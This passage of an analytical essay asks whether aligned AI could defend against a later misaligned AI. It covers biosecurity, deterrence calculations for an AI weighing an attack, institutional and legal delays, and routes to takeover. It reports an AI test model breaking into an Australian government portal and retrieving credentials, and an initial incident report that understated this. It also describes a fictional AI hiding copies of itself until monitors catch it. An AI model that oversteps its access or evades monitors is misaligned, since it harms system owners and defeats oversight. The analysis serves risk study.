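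DNA synthesis screening is meant to keep people from making dangerous pathogens. Companies that make DNA to order check the customer and check the requested sequence against known dangerous ones. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily, but a determined buyer needs only one that doesn't. In May 2025, a presidential order gave American officials 90 days to revise the federal screening rules, and they missed the deadline. The software can change much faster than the rules. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that screening programs missed many AI-redesigned toxins. After an update, the programs caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The slowest step is therefore getting every supplier in every country to screen.

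Vaccines are the clearest example of how little faster design may help. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within two days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American and European regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. Most of the remaining time went to trials and manufacturing. A year after the first authorizations, less than half the world's population had completed a course of vaccination.

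CEPI, an international vaccine coalition, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The United States has moved in the other direction, and in August 2025 its health department announced that it was ending 22 mRNA vaccine projects. Even in 100 days, an unchecked outbreak that doubled every four days would grow from one case to more than 33 million. A fast vaccine is most useful when cleaner air and masks have already slowed the spread.

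### Installing the defenses before the attack

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees with Buterin that a rival company with aligned superintelligence could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, including a bioweapon, and deploy them quickly enough. But he fears that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned one would lose. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied in the same discussion that a six-month lag seemed tolerable, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years.

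The aligned systems are ahead of a late entrant, which removes Kokotajlo's main worry. Davidson's point then becomes a problem for the defenders, because a six-month lead helps little if the defenses take years to install. If the unprotected share halved every 12 months, as in the slowest case earlier, Buterin's three measures would each reach only 29 percent of transmission in six months, and the measles-like disease would still have a reproduction number of 8.6. After 30 months that number would be 1.9, and a disease that began at 3 would have fallen to 0.4.

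Robots could build more robot factories, and the growing workforce might put lamps in every building faster than any past construction program. But the late entrant does not have to match that effort, because a pathogen copies itself and may need only one laboratory. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone would pay for such defenses in advance, given how little governments invested in them even after COVID-19.

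### A trial with laboratory novices

How much time defenders have also depends on when AI can get dangerous laboratory work done. A misaligned AI without robots needs people to do the work, and few people with the right training would help it. If it could talk an untrained person through the work, it would have many more possible helpers.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

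Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). At growing cells, 69 percent of AI users succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, though both differences could be due to chance. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

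So few people completed the core tasks that the trial could not rule out a sizable benefit from AI. Experts had predicted that 27 percent of the AI group would complete them. At the actual completion rate, Hong and colleagues had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models in the study are also old. Participants spent most of their time using systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived in the last weeks. The newest model, Claude Opus 4.1, came out more than seven months before Mythos Preview. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do, and note that later tools make fewer errors with genetic sequences.

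The trial is good evidence that in mid-2025 AI models with strong scores on biology tests did not turn novices into competent virologists. This suggests that defenders had more time than the test scores implied. It is much weaker evidence about a late entrant, which might recruit a trained biologist or rent an automated laboratory. The researchers also gave participants their materials, whereas a real attacker would have to get past DNA screening.

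### Mirror life

Buterin says that his biological arguments do not cover mirror life. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. None exists, and nobody yet knows how to build one.

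In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues, some of whom had hoped to create mirror bacteria, warned against doing so in *Science*. The immune system recognizes many microbes by the shape of their molecules, so it might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it either. It could then spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it. Adamala and colleagues thought building one would take at least a decade, and recommended that scientists not try, and funders not pay for it, unless new evidence showed it to be safe. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, to continue.

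Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror-image molecules, disputed the urgency in *Nature* in 2025, arguing that mirror organisms are a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could block valuable research. In July 2026, the biosecurity newsletter *Five Things* reported on a later paper suggesting that most antibiotics would not work against mirror bacteria.

Prevention has an unusual advantage over defense against mirror bacteria. Filters and ultraviolet light should work on them, because neither depends on the handedness of their molecules, but nobody can install these across farmland and forests or vaccinate every vulnerable species. Stopping the research needed to create mirror bacteria would affect a small number of laboratories and sacrifice little today. It would also leave a misaligned AI that arrived later with more to discover.

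Early aligned AI could erode that protection by making all biological research easier. If AI made the research ten times faster, a decade's work would take one year. The remaining delay would depend on how quickly experiments can run and on whether laboratories refuse the work. Preventing the research therefore gives defenders time, but an AI with its own laboratory could ignore a moratorium.

### When would a misaligned AI be deterred?

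Buterin argues that deterrence can work because an attack likely to fail in part is a bad gamble for an AI with a lot to lose. He thinks even mirror life and tiny killer drones would not give it a sudden, clean victory. Kokotajlo grants that real events would probably be messier than the quick extermination in *AI 2027*, but he still expects humanity to lose if its leaders trust a misaligned superintelligence.

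Attacking is a bad gamble for a misaligned AI unless its chance of success is high enough. Let full control of the future be worth 1 to the AI. Let s be what it expects to get if it does not attack, f what it would keep after a failed attack, and p its chance of success. Attacking is the better choice only if p + (1 − p)f is greater than s, so p must be greater than (s − f)/(1 − f).

If Consensus-1, the AI that runs most of the world in *AI 2027*, expects to keep 60 percent of what it wants by staying at peace and nothing after a failed attack, it should attack only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. A late entrant hiding on rented servers might expect to get only 1 percent by staying at peace, so an attack would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 1 percent. Defenses far stronger than needed to deter Consensus-1 might therefore not deter the late entrant.

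The risk of an attack can increase over time. As aligned systems improve and investigators search more computers, a hidden AI may expect to grow weaker and so have less reason to wait. An AI that expects to grow unnoticed has more to lose by attacking early, but it may only be delaying the attack until its chances improve.

Deterrence also requires that a failed attack leave the AI worse off than peace would. Suppose the AI expects to get 30 percent of what it wants through peace, and would still get 25 percent after a failed attack because nobody could trace the pathogen to it. Attacking is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 7 percent. Investigators who can trace an outbreak to its source therefore help deter attacks, even though they don't stop the disease.

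A late entrant may have a different reason to hold back because it needs people. If it has few robots, a pathogen that killed most power plant workers and chip makers could shut down the machines it runs on. This protection weakens as robots do more of the economy's work, a change the early aligned systems may bring about. The protection also fails against an AI that would accept its own destruction to achieve some other goal.

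Defenders could instead try to make peace more attractive by offering a misaligned AI a guaranteed share of future resources. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter in Kokotajlo's discussion, thinks unaided humans could not make such a deal with a superintelligence, because they could not verify or enforce it, and any checking tool the AI gave them would contain a trap. People with aligned AI of similar ability would be in a better position, since they could build their own tools.

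Deterrence also depends on what the AI believes. A secret stockpile can save lives but can't discourage an attack. However, a government that publishes its plans in enough detail to be convincing may reveal which cities have no sensors. An overconfident AI could also attack defenses that would defeat it, and the outbreak might kill millions of people before the attack failed. Deterrence therefore cannot replace the lamps, respirators and vaccines.

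## Can institutions deploy the defenses they are offered?

Governments would do most of the work of ordering, funding and delivering biological defenses such as lamps, respirators and vaccines, while thousands of separate companies, hospitals and utilities have to install software repairs. An agency may take months to approve a purchase however fast factories become, so the optimists' case also depends on AI speeding up the agency.

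### How AI might help officials

Better forecasts would let officials start earlier in Toner's adaptation buffer, if the people who control budgets believed them. The Forecasting Research Institute tests how well people and language models predict future events. In October 2025 it reported that the best model was still less accurate than superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, but that models were on course to catch up in about a year.

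AI can also draft rules, contracts and briefings. In a British government trial published in June 2025, 20,000 officials used Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months and estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, about 6 percent of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated Copilot separately and found no robust evidence that the time saved made its staff more productive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but faster drafting may not speed up a decision if the draft still has to wait for a committee to meet.

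In negotiations, each side could have AI search for terms that both would accept. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that small groups of British people who disagreed about public questions preferred an AI's statement of their common ground to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. Unlike the people in the study, rival states negotiating over AI have secrets to protect and much to lose, so they also need a way to check that the other side is complying.

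AI might make such checks easier to accept. Suppose two countries agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model. Both could examine an AI inspector, and each could then let a copy of it read its data centers' records and report only whether any model had exceeded the limit. The countries could erase that copy afterward, so neither would learn the other's designs. But the inspector would see only the data centers that each country declared, and both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the inspector.

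Incident monitoring has been used more in practice, because AI companies already monitor their own systems. A monitor, often another AI model, reads what agents are doing and alerts a person when something looks wrong. In 2026, an OpenAI model broke into an Australian government website, and the incident gives some idea of which delays better monitoring could remove.

### The Medicare portal case

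In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website about Australia's public health insurance. It ran commands, read source code and wrote files to the server while still looking for the figure. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen anyone's medical records.

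Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The table uses Australian dates. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from June 18, the date in California when the model got in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The model breaks into the portal | 0 |
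| August 12 | OpenAI has recorded the intrusion internally by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| September 11 | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| September 15 | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the intrusion | 92 |

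OpenAI caused most of the delay. It found the intrusion only when it reviewed billions of old training and test runs, which it began doing after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face in July. It then took about another month to email Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day, so the email sat unread for almost 36 hours. Its security team began testing the claim after the weekend and took the portal offline the next day.

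OpenAI says its current monitors would have detected the activity and flagged it for urgent staff review. If that is right, and OpenAI had then told the agency within 72 hours, the portal could have gone offline in about nine days instead of 88. Using AI to help Services Australia read its email would have saved a few days at most.

A late entrant might not trigger any such warning, because a reckless actor may not monitor its own system and a thief would be unlikely to report what a stolen model had done. Services Australia would then have to detect the intruder itself, which it apparently had not done in the twelve weeks before OpenAI wrote.

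OpenAI's first report was also incomplete. Its email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this on September 18. The public statement that IT-Online reproduces lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Officials had meanwhile rated the incident's impact as low. An AI system that compared the email with the server's logs might have spotted the discrepancy much sooner, provided the logs were complete.

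### Who may stop a misaligned system?

Defensive AI works for people and organisations that have to obey the law, so it can find an intruder without having the right to shut it down. Its powers depend on whom it works for. An owner who has lost control of a system and wants help can give permission. It is harder to stop a system that is running abroad, or one whose owner refuses to turn it off, perhaps because they think it is harmless or want it to take over.

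A private security company could use AI to protect its customers' machines and block traffic from the misaligned system. It could also ask the company hosting that system to close the account. But in most countries, the security company would commit a crime if it broke into the host's servers, even to defend a customer. An account holder who refuses to cooperate can therefore ignore the security company unless a court or the hosting company steps in.

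Police have wider powers, but they can normally act only after somebody has broken a law. With a warrant, they can seize an unwilling owner's computers in their own territory, but they normally need another country's help to act against a system there. A 2013 review for the White House estimated that the United States took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for electronic evidence. Open models have recently lagged closed ones by only two to seven months. AI could write such a request in a minute, but officials and judges in the other country would still have to approve it.

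The Medicare case suggests that police may not act even in their own country. Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* says it is unclear whether the intrusion broke any Australian law. The Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Criminal liability often depends on intent, and OpenAI says it never authorised the model to break in. A government review suggested a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent such harm. The offence would not help against an AI that gained power legally, for instance by persuading people to put it in charge of their companies.

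An army can operate abroad, within the laws of war, but usually not against its own country's citizens, so it is poorly suited to dealing with an owner at home who refuses to stop running a dangerous AI system. If a hostile state is running the system, attacking its data center could start a war. The government would have to weigh that risk against a danger that perhaps only its own AI has detected so far.

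An intelligence service could sabotage the system in secret to avoid a public confrontation, but the other state may retaliate if it traces the attack. Intelligence services also do more routine work. In the Medicare case, the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, helped Services Australia understand the intrusion and arranged a call with OpenAI's security team for five days later.

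The last possibility is an AI that acts as the sovereign, either by carrying out the functions of the state or by advising its leader so closely that it effectively governs. It could direct the police, army and intelligence services together, without waiting for one office to brief another. It could use every power the constitution allows against an unwilling owner at home, but it would have no more right to act abroad than any other government. This is also the most dangerous form if the early systems do not stay aligned, because a hidden flaw could give a misaligned AI control of a country before any late entrant appeared.

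More capable AI does not by itself give any of these defenders more legal authority. A government with enough political support can already close a dangerous AI project before anyone deploys the system, but without that support it cannot do so legally, however good its AI is. Aligned AI could help win the support by demonstrating the danger, and could help legislators prepare emergency powers. Those powers might threaten people's freedom, which gives people a reason to oppose them.

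Acting legally has advantages too. Banks, telephone companies and cloud providers can cooperate openly with police and security companies. If a late entrant rents its chips from a cooperative provider, defenders may be able to stop it by getting the provider to close one account. It is much harder to stop if its owner controls the hardware it runs on and that hardware is in a country that will not help.

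### When new laws take effect

Institutions can wait a long time for new authority even when almost everyone supports granting it. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that the Illinois House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 votes to none in May 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed it. The governor signed the act on July 6, making Illinois the first American state to require yearly independent audits of the largest AI developers' safety practices.

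The Illinois audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets the law's size threshold, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, also starts on January 1, 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Only lighter duties, such as disclosing who owns the company, start in 2027.

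Lawmakers first planned for the law to take effect in 2027 but postponed that date while amending the bill. They chose the delay, so faster drafting could not have prevented it. AI might help companies and auditors prepare sooner, which would make an earlier date easier to accept.

The first audit duties take effect nearly 18 months after the governor signed the law. If open models keep improving at their recent pace, they will match the best models available at the signing long before the audits start. The audits apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that use over 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. A thief or a small laboratory would be exempt, and a hostile state could ignore the law.

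The European Union's duties for comparable developers began earlier, but also took years to introduce. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess serious risks and report serious incidents since August 2025, more than two years before the Illinois audits begin. The Act let the Commission fine these developers only from August 2026, over five years after the proposal. The EU has also postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 at the earliest.

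These laws regulate AI developers but don't require a hospital or a small manufacturer to install better defenses, so the pace of ordinary business adoption also matters. In the US Census Bureau's regular survey, 3.7 percent of firms in autumn 2023 said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. In August 2025 the figure was still just under 10 percent. When the Bureau later asked about AI use in any business function, roughly a fifth of firms said they used it.

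On the narrower question, the share of firms without AI fell from about 96 to 90 percent in nearly two years, much more slowly than in the slowest case considered earlier, where the unprotected share of systems halved every year. The comparison is too pessimistic for some defenses, since a firm can get safer software from its suppliers without using AI itself, and adoption often speeds up after a slow start. It is more relevant to defenses that each firm has to choose, pay for and set up.

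### Does visible danger make institutions faster?

Institutions may move faster once people can see the danger, and some responses in 2026 support this. By the end of September, OpenAI had blocked live internet access in the environments where it ran this kind of research task, and had paused training and testing with tools for its most capable models. In October, Australian officials took several government websites offline and urgently patched them after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language.

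The organisations involved could do these things quickly because they already had the authority, but Australia's new legal powers will take longer. On November 10, about seven weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusion, his government announced plans for an AI safety regulator, independent testing of models and rapid reporting of incidents. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement included no draft law, starting date or threshold for which companies it would cover. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027. The incident strengthened an existing plan, since Albanese had committed to national AI standards in July, before OpenAI told him about the intrusion.

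Australia also has to find people to carry out the plan. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pledges Task Force After Hacking Of Australia Government Website* reports that OpenAI offered Australian organisations technical help and credits to use its AI for cyber defense. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test dangerous models and investigate serious incidents. Aligned AI could do some of that work, but officials would still need enough expertise to judge whether the AI had done it properly.

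In Illinois, supporters of the audit law also pointed to harm that had already happened. Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, cited a mass shooting that he called AI-inspired and an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). He also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model. These dangers may have helped the bill pass, but lawmakers still changed its starting date.

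In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano writes that in 2019 he put the chance that humanity would respond well to a large new danger at about even, and that COVID lowered his confidence. He sees a good chance that the world would respond in a totally unproductive way even if people agreed that powerful AI was dangerous.

COVID is strong evidence against relying on a danger's visibility alone to produce an adequate response, because almost everyone could see the danger. But it led to vaccines within a year, so it does not show that institutions are always slow. The 2026 incidents are a weaker test of what governments can do under pressure. The Medicare intrusion is not known to have exposed any patient records, and officials had little reason to treat it as an emergency on the scale of COVID.

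Christiano thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how strongly and effectively governments would respond if an AI developer covertly tried to take over the world. Governments have long experience defending their power against rivals, and would probably recognise a late entrant as another rival if it openly threatened them. They have a worse record of paying for protection against disasters that have not happened yet.

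A patient late entrant would have good reason to avoid looking like a rival until it was ready to attack. Smaller incidents could still warn governments, as the Medicare intrusion did. But aligned systems may stop most attacks, which would make such warnings rarer and governments more tempted to spend less on defense.

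## Which advantages does an attacker keep after the world is hardened?

Suppose governments and companies overcome these delays. They install the software repairs, put lamps and filters in public buildings, and keep paying for defense even in years without major attacks. The optimists' third premise is that such defenses cover every route to takeover. That premise is false if an attacker that arrives late still has a decisive advantage that more time and money don't remove.

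Attackers fairly reliably lose some advantages over time, including unpatched software, badly defended servers and easy profits from online work. They have these advantages only because defenders have not finished their job.

Other advantages come from being the attacker. A late entrant chooses where and when to strike, so it can concentrate on one target while defenders spread their effort over all of them. It can commit crimes, it doesn't need anyone's permission, and it may be content with results that no person would accept. Ten more years of repairs would change little of this. Many of these advantages help an AI destroy things more than they help it rule, so whether they matter for takeover depends on what it could win with them.

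### One open route

otto.barten and Martin put the worry compactly in what they call the "single domain theorem". If an attacker can beat the defenders in just one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, then the whole defense fails. A domain here is an area of ability, such as hacking, manipulating people or inventing new technology.

Defenders must close every route to takeover, which is hard even if they are likely to close each one. Suppose, for illustration, that five routes would each be enough for takeover, and that defenders have an independent 95 percent chance of closing each. The chance of closing all five is then 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent, which leaves a 23 percent chance that at least one stays open. With twenty routes, the chance of closing them all drops to about 36 percent. To be 95 percent sure of closing all five, defenders would need to be about 99 percent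 sure of closing each.

These chances are unlikely to be independent. A government that is good at biosecurity is probably good at computer security too, so successes tend to come together, which could raise the chance of closing all five routes from 77 percent to as much as 95. If spending on one route takes money from another, the chance falls, but not below 75 percent, because five risks of 5 percent can't add up to more than 25. A sixth route that nobody has thought of would make a bigger difference. If defenders had only an even chance of having closed it by luck, the 77 percent would fall to 39.

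Even if a route to takeover is open, the AI has to find it, and testing the defenses may give the AI away. The theorem is also true almost by definition, so its relevance depends on whether any one domain is sufficient for takeover. otto.barten and Martin say it is unclear how strong an AI would have to be in a single domain, though they find it plausible that making an incredibly deadly bioweapon would be enough. But takeover means lasting control, and a pathogen can kill billions of people without putting the AI in charge.

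They also rate the current balance between offense and defense in several domains. A domain is offense-dominant if attacking takes far fewer resources than defending against the attack. The middle column below gives their ratings, which they call speculative, and the last column describes what an AI would gain by winning only in that domain.

| Domain | Their rating of today's balance | What winning there alone would give an AI |
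|---|---|---|
| Biology | Strongly offense-dominant | Mass death, and a threat to use against governments |
| Hacking | Moderately offense-dominant | Computing power, money, and the ability to cause blackouts |
| Persuading the public | Unclear, perhaps offense-dominant | Political influence, which people might later withdraw |
| Persuading individuals | Unclear, depends on the context | Helpers, possibly including people in power |
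| Physical attack | Depends on the context | Destruction, or control if it has enough machines to hold what it takes |
| Business and crime | Uncertain | Money and access |

Persuading individuals comes closest to being enough for a takeover, because a few people already command armies and data centers. An AI that won the lasting trust of a head of government would not need to defeat that country's army. In the domains where the attacker's advantage looks largest, winning would mostly let the AI destroy things or gain resources, and it would still have a lot to do before it took over.

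### Attacks that need several steps

In one short takeover that otto.barten and Martin describe, the AI escapes from its training environment, convinces a person to copy it onto a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon, and threatens to fire again unless people obey. If defenders have an independent 50 percent chance of stopping each of these four steps, the AI succeeds only about 6 percent of the time.

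In the "Swiss cheese model" of safety, every layer of defense has holes, but an attack succeeds only if it finds a hole in every layer. In a story that otto.barten and Martin use to illustrate the model, a logistics AI called LogiCore-7 passes its alignment tests despite a hidden flaw in its goals. It hides copies of itself in neighboring systems, describing them as protection against breakdowns, and breaks into control systems at partner warehouses. Security software then detects unusual encrypted traffic, and a separate monitor flags the computing power the AI is spending on copies. Staff compare the two alerts and cut it off. The story is invented, so it can't show that the monitors would work. LogiCore-7 is also a commercial product running where other people can watch it, whereas a late entrant might run on a reckless owner's hardware.

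The 6 percent figure assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step and that the steps are independent. With two tries at each step, the attacker has a 75 percent chance of passing each one and a 32 percent chance of passing them all. The steps may also not be independent, because an AI good enough to escape is probably good at persuasion too. Suppose half of all late entrants have a 90 percent chance at every step and the other half have a 10 percent chance. The average at each step is still 50 percent, but about 33 percent of attacks would succeed, nearly all of them by the stronger AIs.

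Having more routes to takeover helps an attacker because only one has to work, but each step a route requires lowers that route's chance of success. A realistic estimate has to count both routes and steps. Suppose there are five routes, each with four steps, and each step has an independent 50 percent chance of success. An AI that can try all five routes has a 28 percent chance that at least one works. If defenders catch it after its first failure, its chance stays at 6 percent. Tracing a failed attack and shutting down the AI behind it can therefore matter as much as making the attack fail.

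Counting routes works better for fast, irreversible attacks. An attacker might do all the preparation for releasing a pathogen in one laboratory, and defenders might notice nothing until people fell ill. Counting steps works better for a long campaign in which the AI has to gather money, chips, robots and allies without alarming anyone. Takeover will usually need such a campaign, either before or after the decisive attack, because the AI must keep its machines running and hold off the survivors. The single-domain argument is therefore a strong reason to think that a hardened world could still suffer a catastrophe, but a weaker reason to think that people would lose control for good.

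### Opportunities that people leave unused

Christiano expects aligned AI to use up unclaimed opportunities ("free energy") before a misaligned AI can exploit them. A commenter on his *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* replied that people will stop aligned AI from using some of them.

An escaped AI could pursue opportunities that people don't trust AI enough to allow. For example, a government might refuse to let a supposedly aligned system secure its nuclear weapons, redesign itself repeatedly, or launch self-copying space probes that nobody can call back. Self-improvement matters most for takeover because it could let a small late entrant grow faster than everyone else. Access to nuclear weapons might allow blackmail, or might only lead to a war that nobody wins.

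People sometimes trust machines with enormous decisions. Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, points to the Soviet Union's Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead. Years of good service from the early aligned systems could make people willing to give them more authority, which might remove part of the attacker's advantage.

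Defenders could close other opportunities only by breaking laws or norms, getting agreement from an implausible number of people, or making large sacrifices now for an uncertain benefit. The commenter's example is "gray goo", a hypothetical swarm of tiny self-copying machines that consumes the living world. The only workable defense might be another swarm that spread through the biosphere first, harming wildlife and crossing borders without permission. The commenter doubts that anyone would release this defensive swarm.

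A misaligned AI can also profit from crime. Law-abiding AIs won't compete for the profits from theft, and otto.barten and Martin add that an AI might need only a small economic footprint to take over. But defenders can make theft harder by improving security, just as Christiano's large coalition can stop a minority without copying its methods. Legal limits on defenders matter less here than when they have to shut down a system abroad.

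A capable AI might not need to break the law. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compares it to a team of lawyers looking for ways to satisfy a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. Lawmakers close such loopholes after companies find them, and Bengio doubts that they would get many chances to do this against an AI smarter than the best legal team. Aligned AI could look for loopholes in advance, as it could for software flaws, but only a legislature can close them, and nobody can prove that a tax code has none left.

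The commenter's remaining examples are acts that no human would want done, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere. Aligned AI can't remove the opportunity for such an act by doing it first, so defenders have to prevent it, which could be much easier or much harder than committing it. The commenter worries that a misaligned AI would choose whichever attack was hardest to prevent. An attack like this would be suicidal for an AI that still needed human workers, but an AI with enough robots to replace them could use it to complete a takeover.

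Another commenter applied this to the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If some free energy can be used up only by something much like a pivotal act, many small improvements won't be enough. If there is no acceptable way to use it up, people would have to prevent any equally capable misaligned AI from existing. Progress could then be smooth, as Christiano expects, but still leave the world about as vulnerable after years of aligned AI as it was before.

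In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) is similarly pessimistic. He thinks good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them enough, and he doubts that better cybersecurity or global coordination would solve the problem. The only feasible remedies may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing all AGI, building a massive defense system, or relying on friendly AGIs that people cannot correct. An AGI that people cannot correct would not need their trust to act, but nobody could overrule it if its goals were wrong.

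These examples make it very likely that aligned AI will leave some opportunities unused, but they don't establish that any of those opportunities is big enough for takeover, and the most dramatic ones involve machines that nobody knows how to build. People also accept measures in an emergency that they reject in peacetime. A late entrant benefits from their reluctance mainly if it can win before they change their minds, so emergency powers that a government agrees on in advance would help more than powers it has to debate during an attack.

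### Do defenders need every ability that attackers have?

Unused opportunities are a problem partly because defenders may never develop the abilities needed to exploit them. Such gaps would be serious if *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* is right that defensive AI needs broadly all the attacker's abilities to provide protection that lasts indefinitely and does not itself harm humanity's prospects. Under the thesis, defenders may need some of these abilities at a higher or lower level than the attacker does, and may need others as well.

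According to the post, attackers and defenders need some of the same knowledge. Burglars and locksmiths both have to understand locks, and hackers and security engineers study the same operating systems. Even when the two sides fight very differently, parts of the conflict require the same skills from both. An occupying army and a guerrilla force, for example, both need soldiers who can shoot in a firefight. These are analogies, and the post includes the caveat that its thesis is not well argued and may be too strong.

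If the thesis is right, it's less alarming when aligned AI comes first, because the aligned systems will have had most of a later misaligned AI's abilities for months. The gaps would be in abilities that defenders had chosen to do without. For example, a careful laboratory might train its systems never to design pathogens, and biologists might avoid working on mirror life. The thesis implies that this restraint leaves them unprepared for an attacker who shows none. Giving up the restraint is also risky, because a thief can steal an AI that is able to design pathogens for defensive research.

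Commenters on the post compared the thesis with Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption. The thesis holds that defensive AI must be at least as capable as the misaligned AI, while strategy-stealing implies that it need not be more capable. One commenter thought that probably neither claim was entirely right.

Formal verification, the exception that the post allows, is one of many general countermeasures, which block a whole class of attacks at once. Simpler ones include air filters, which catch particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus they carry. Remote hackers cannot reach a reactor that has no network connection. If launching a missile takes two people with two keys, an AI that has fooled one of them must still fool the other. These measures all take less skill than the attacks they block, so weak defenders can use them against strong attackers.

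Each measure protects against only one class of attack. The filter doesn't protect against contaminated food, and the reactor still has employees whom an AI could bribe. General countermeasures can close many routes with few resources, which improves the odds in the earlier calculation, but they don't show whether defenders have listed every route. The symmetry thesis also doesn't cover what would happen after a defense failed. It concerns what defenders need, and applies equally whether an attacker wants to rule the world or only to wreck it.

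### What happens when both sides get stronger

Even if defenders match every ability of the attacker, further growth in those abilities may favor one side. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe built simple models of ground invasions and of attacks that exploit software flaws. In both cases, growing investment by the two sides favored the attacker while investment was low and the defender once it was high. They call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

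A simplified version of the software case shows why this happens. Suppose a program has 20 flaws. An attacker and a defender search it independently, and each has probability p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, and the attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed. The chance that the attacker finds a particular flaw and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the attacker's overall chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰.

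| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

When both sides search badly for flaws, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both search extremely well, the defender has already repaired almost everything the attacker finds, and Vitalik Buterin's optimism about the "endgame" of cybersecurity applies to this case. The danger lies between these extremes, where the world can be worse off than if neither side had the new tools. Defenders who had found thousands of flaws with Mythos Preview but repaired only a fraction of them were probably still at this middle stage.

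Defenders are safer when they find more of the flaws than the attacker does. If they find 99 percent and the attacker finds 90 percent, the attacker gets in about 17 percent of the time. If those rates are swapped, the attacker gets in 88 percent of the time.

The pattern depends on defenders being able to use up a limited stock of weaknesses. Companies add to that stock whenever they release new software. The assumption is even more doubtful in biology, because nobody can list every possible pathogen, and discovering one does not make people immune to it. More biological research on both sides could therefore keep favoring attackers unless defenders put their effort into measures such as filters. The model also describes a fight over a single target, and losing a program, or even a power grid, falls short of takeover or extinction.

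*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* draws on research that began with wars between states to argue that people who worry about catastrophes put too much faith in defensive technology and too little in institutions that keep alliances together, investigate dangers and deal with them. Defensive technology can also look like preparation for attack. A country that alone had protected its people against a disease could release that disease more safely, so its rivals might respond by building weapons of their own. That would leave more weapons for a late entrant to steal, but sharing the protection widely would avoid much of the problem.

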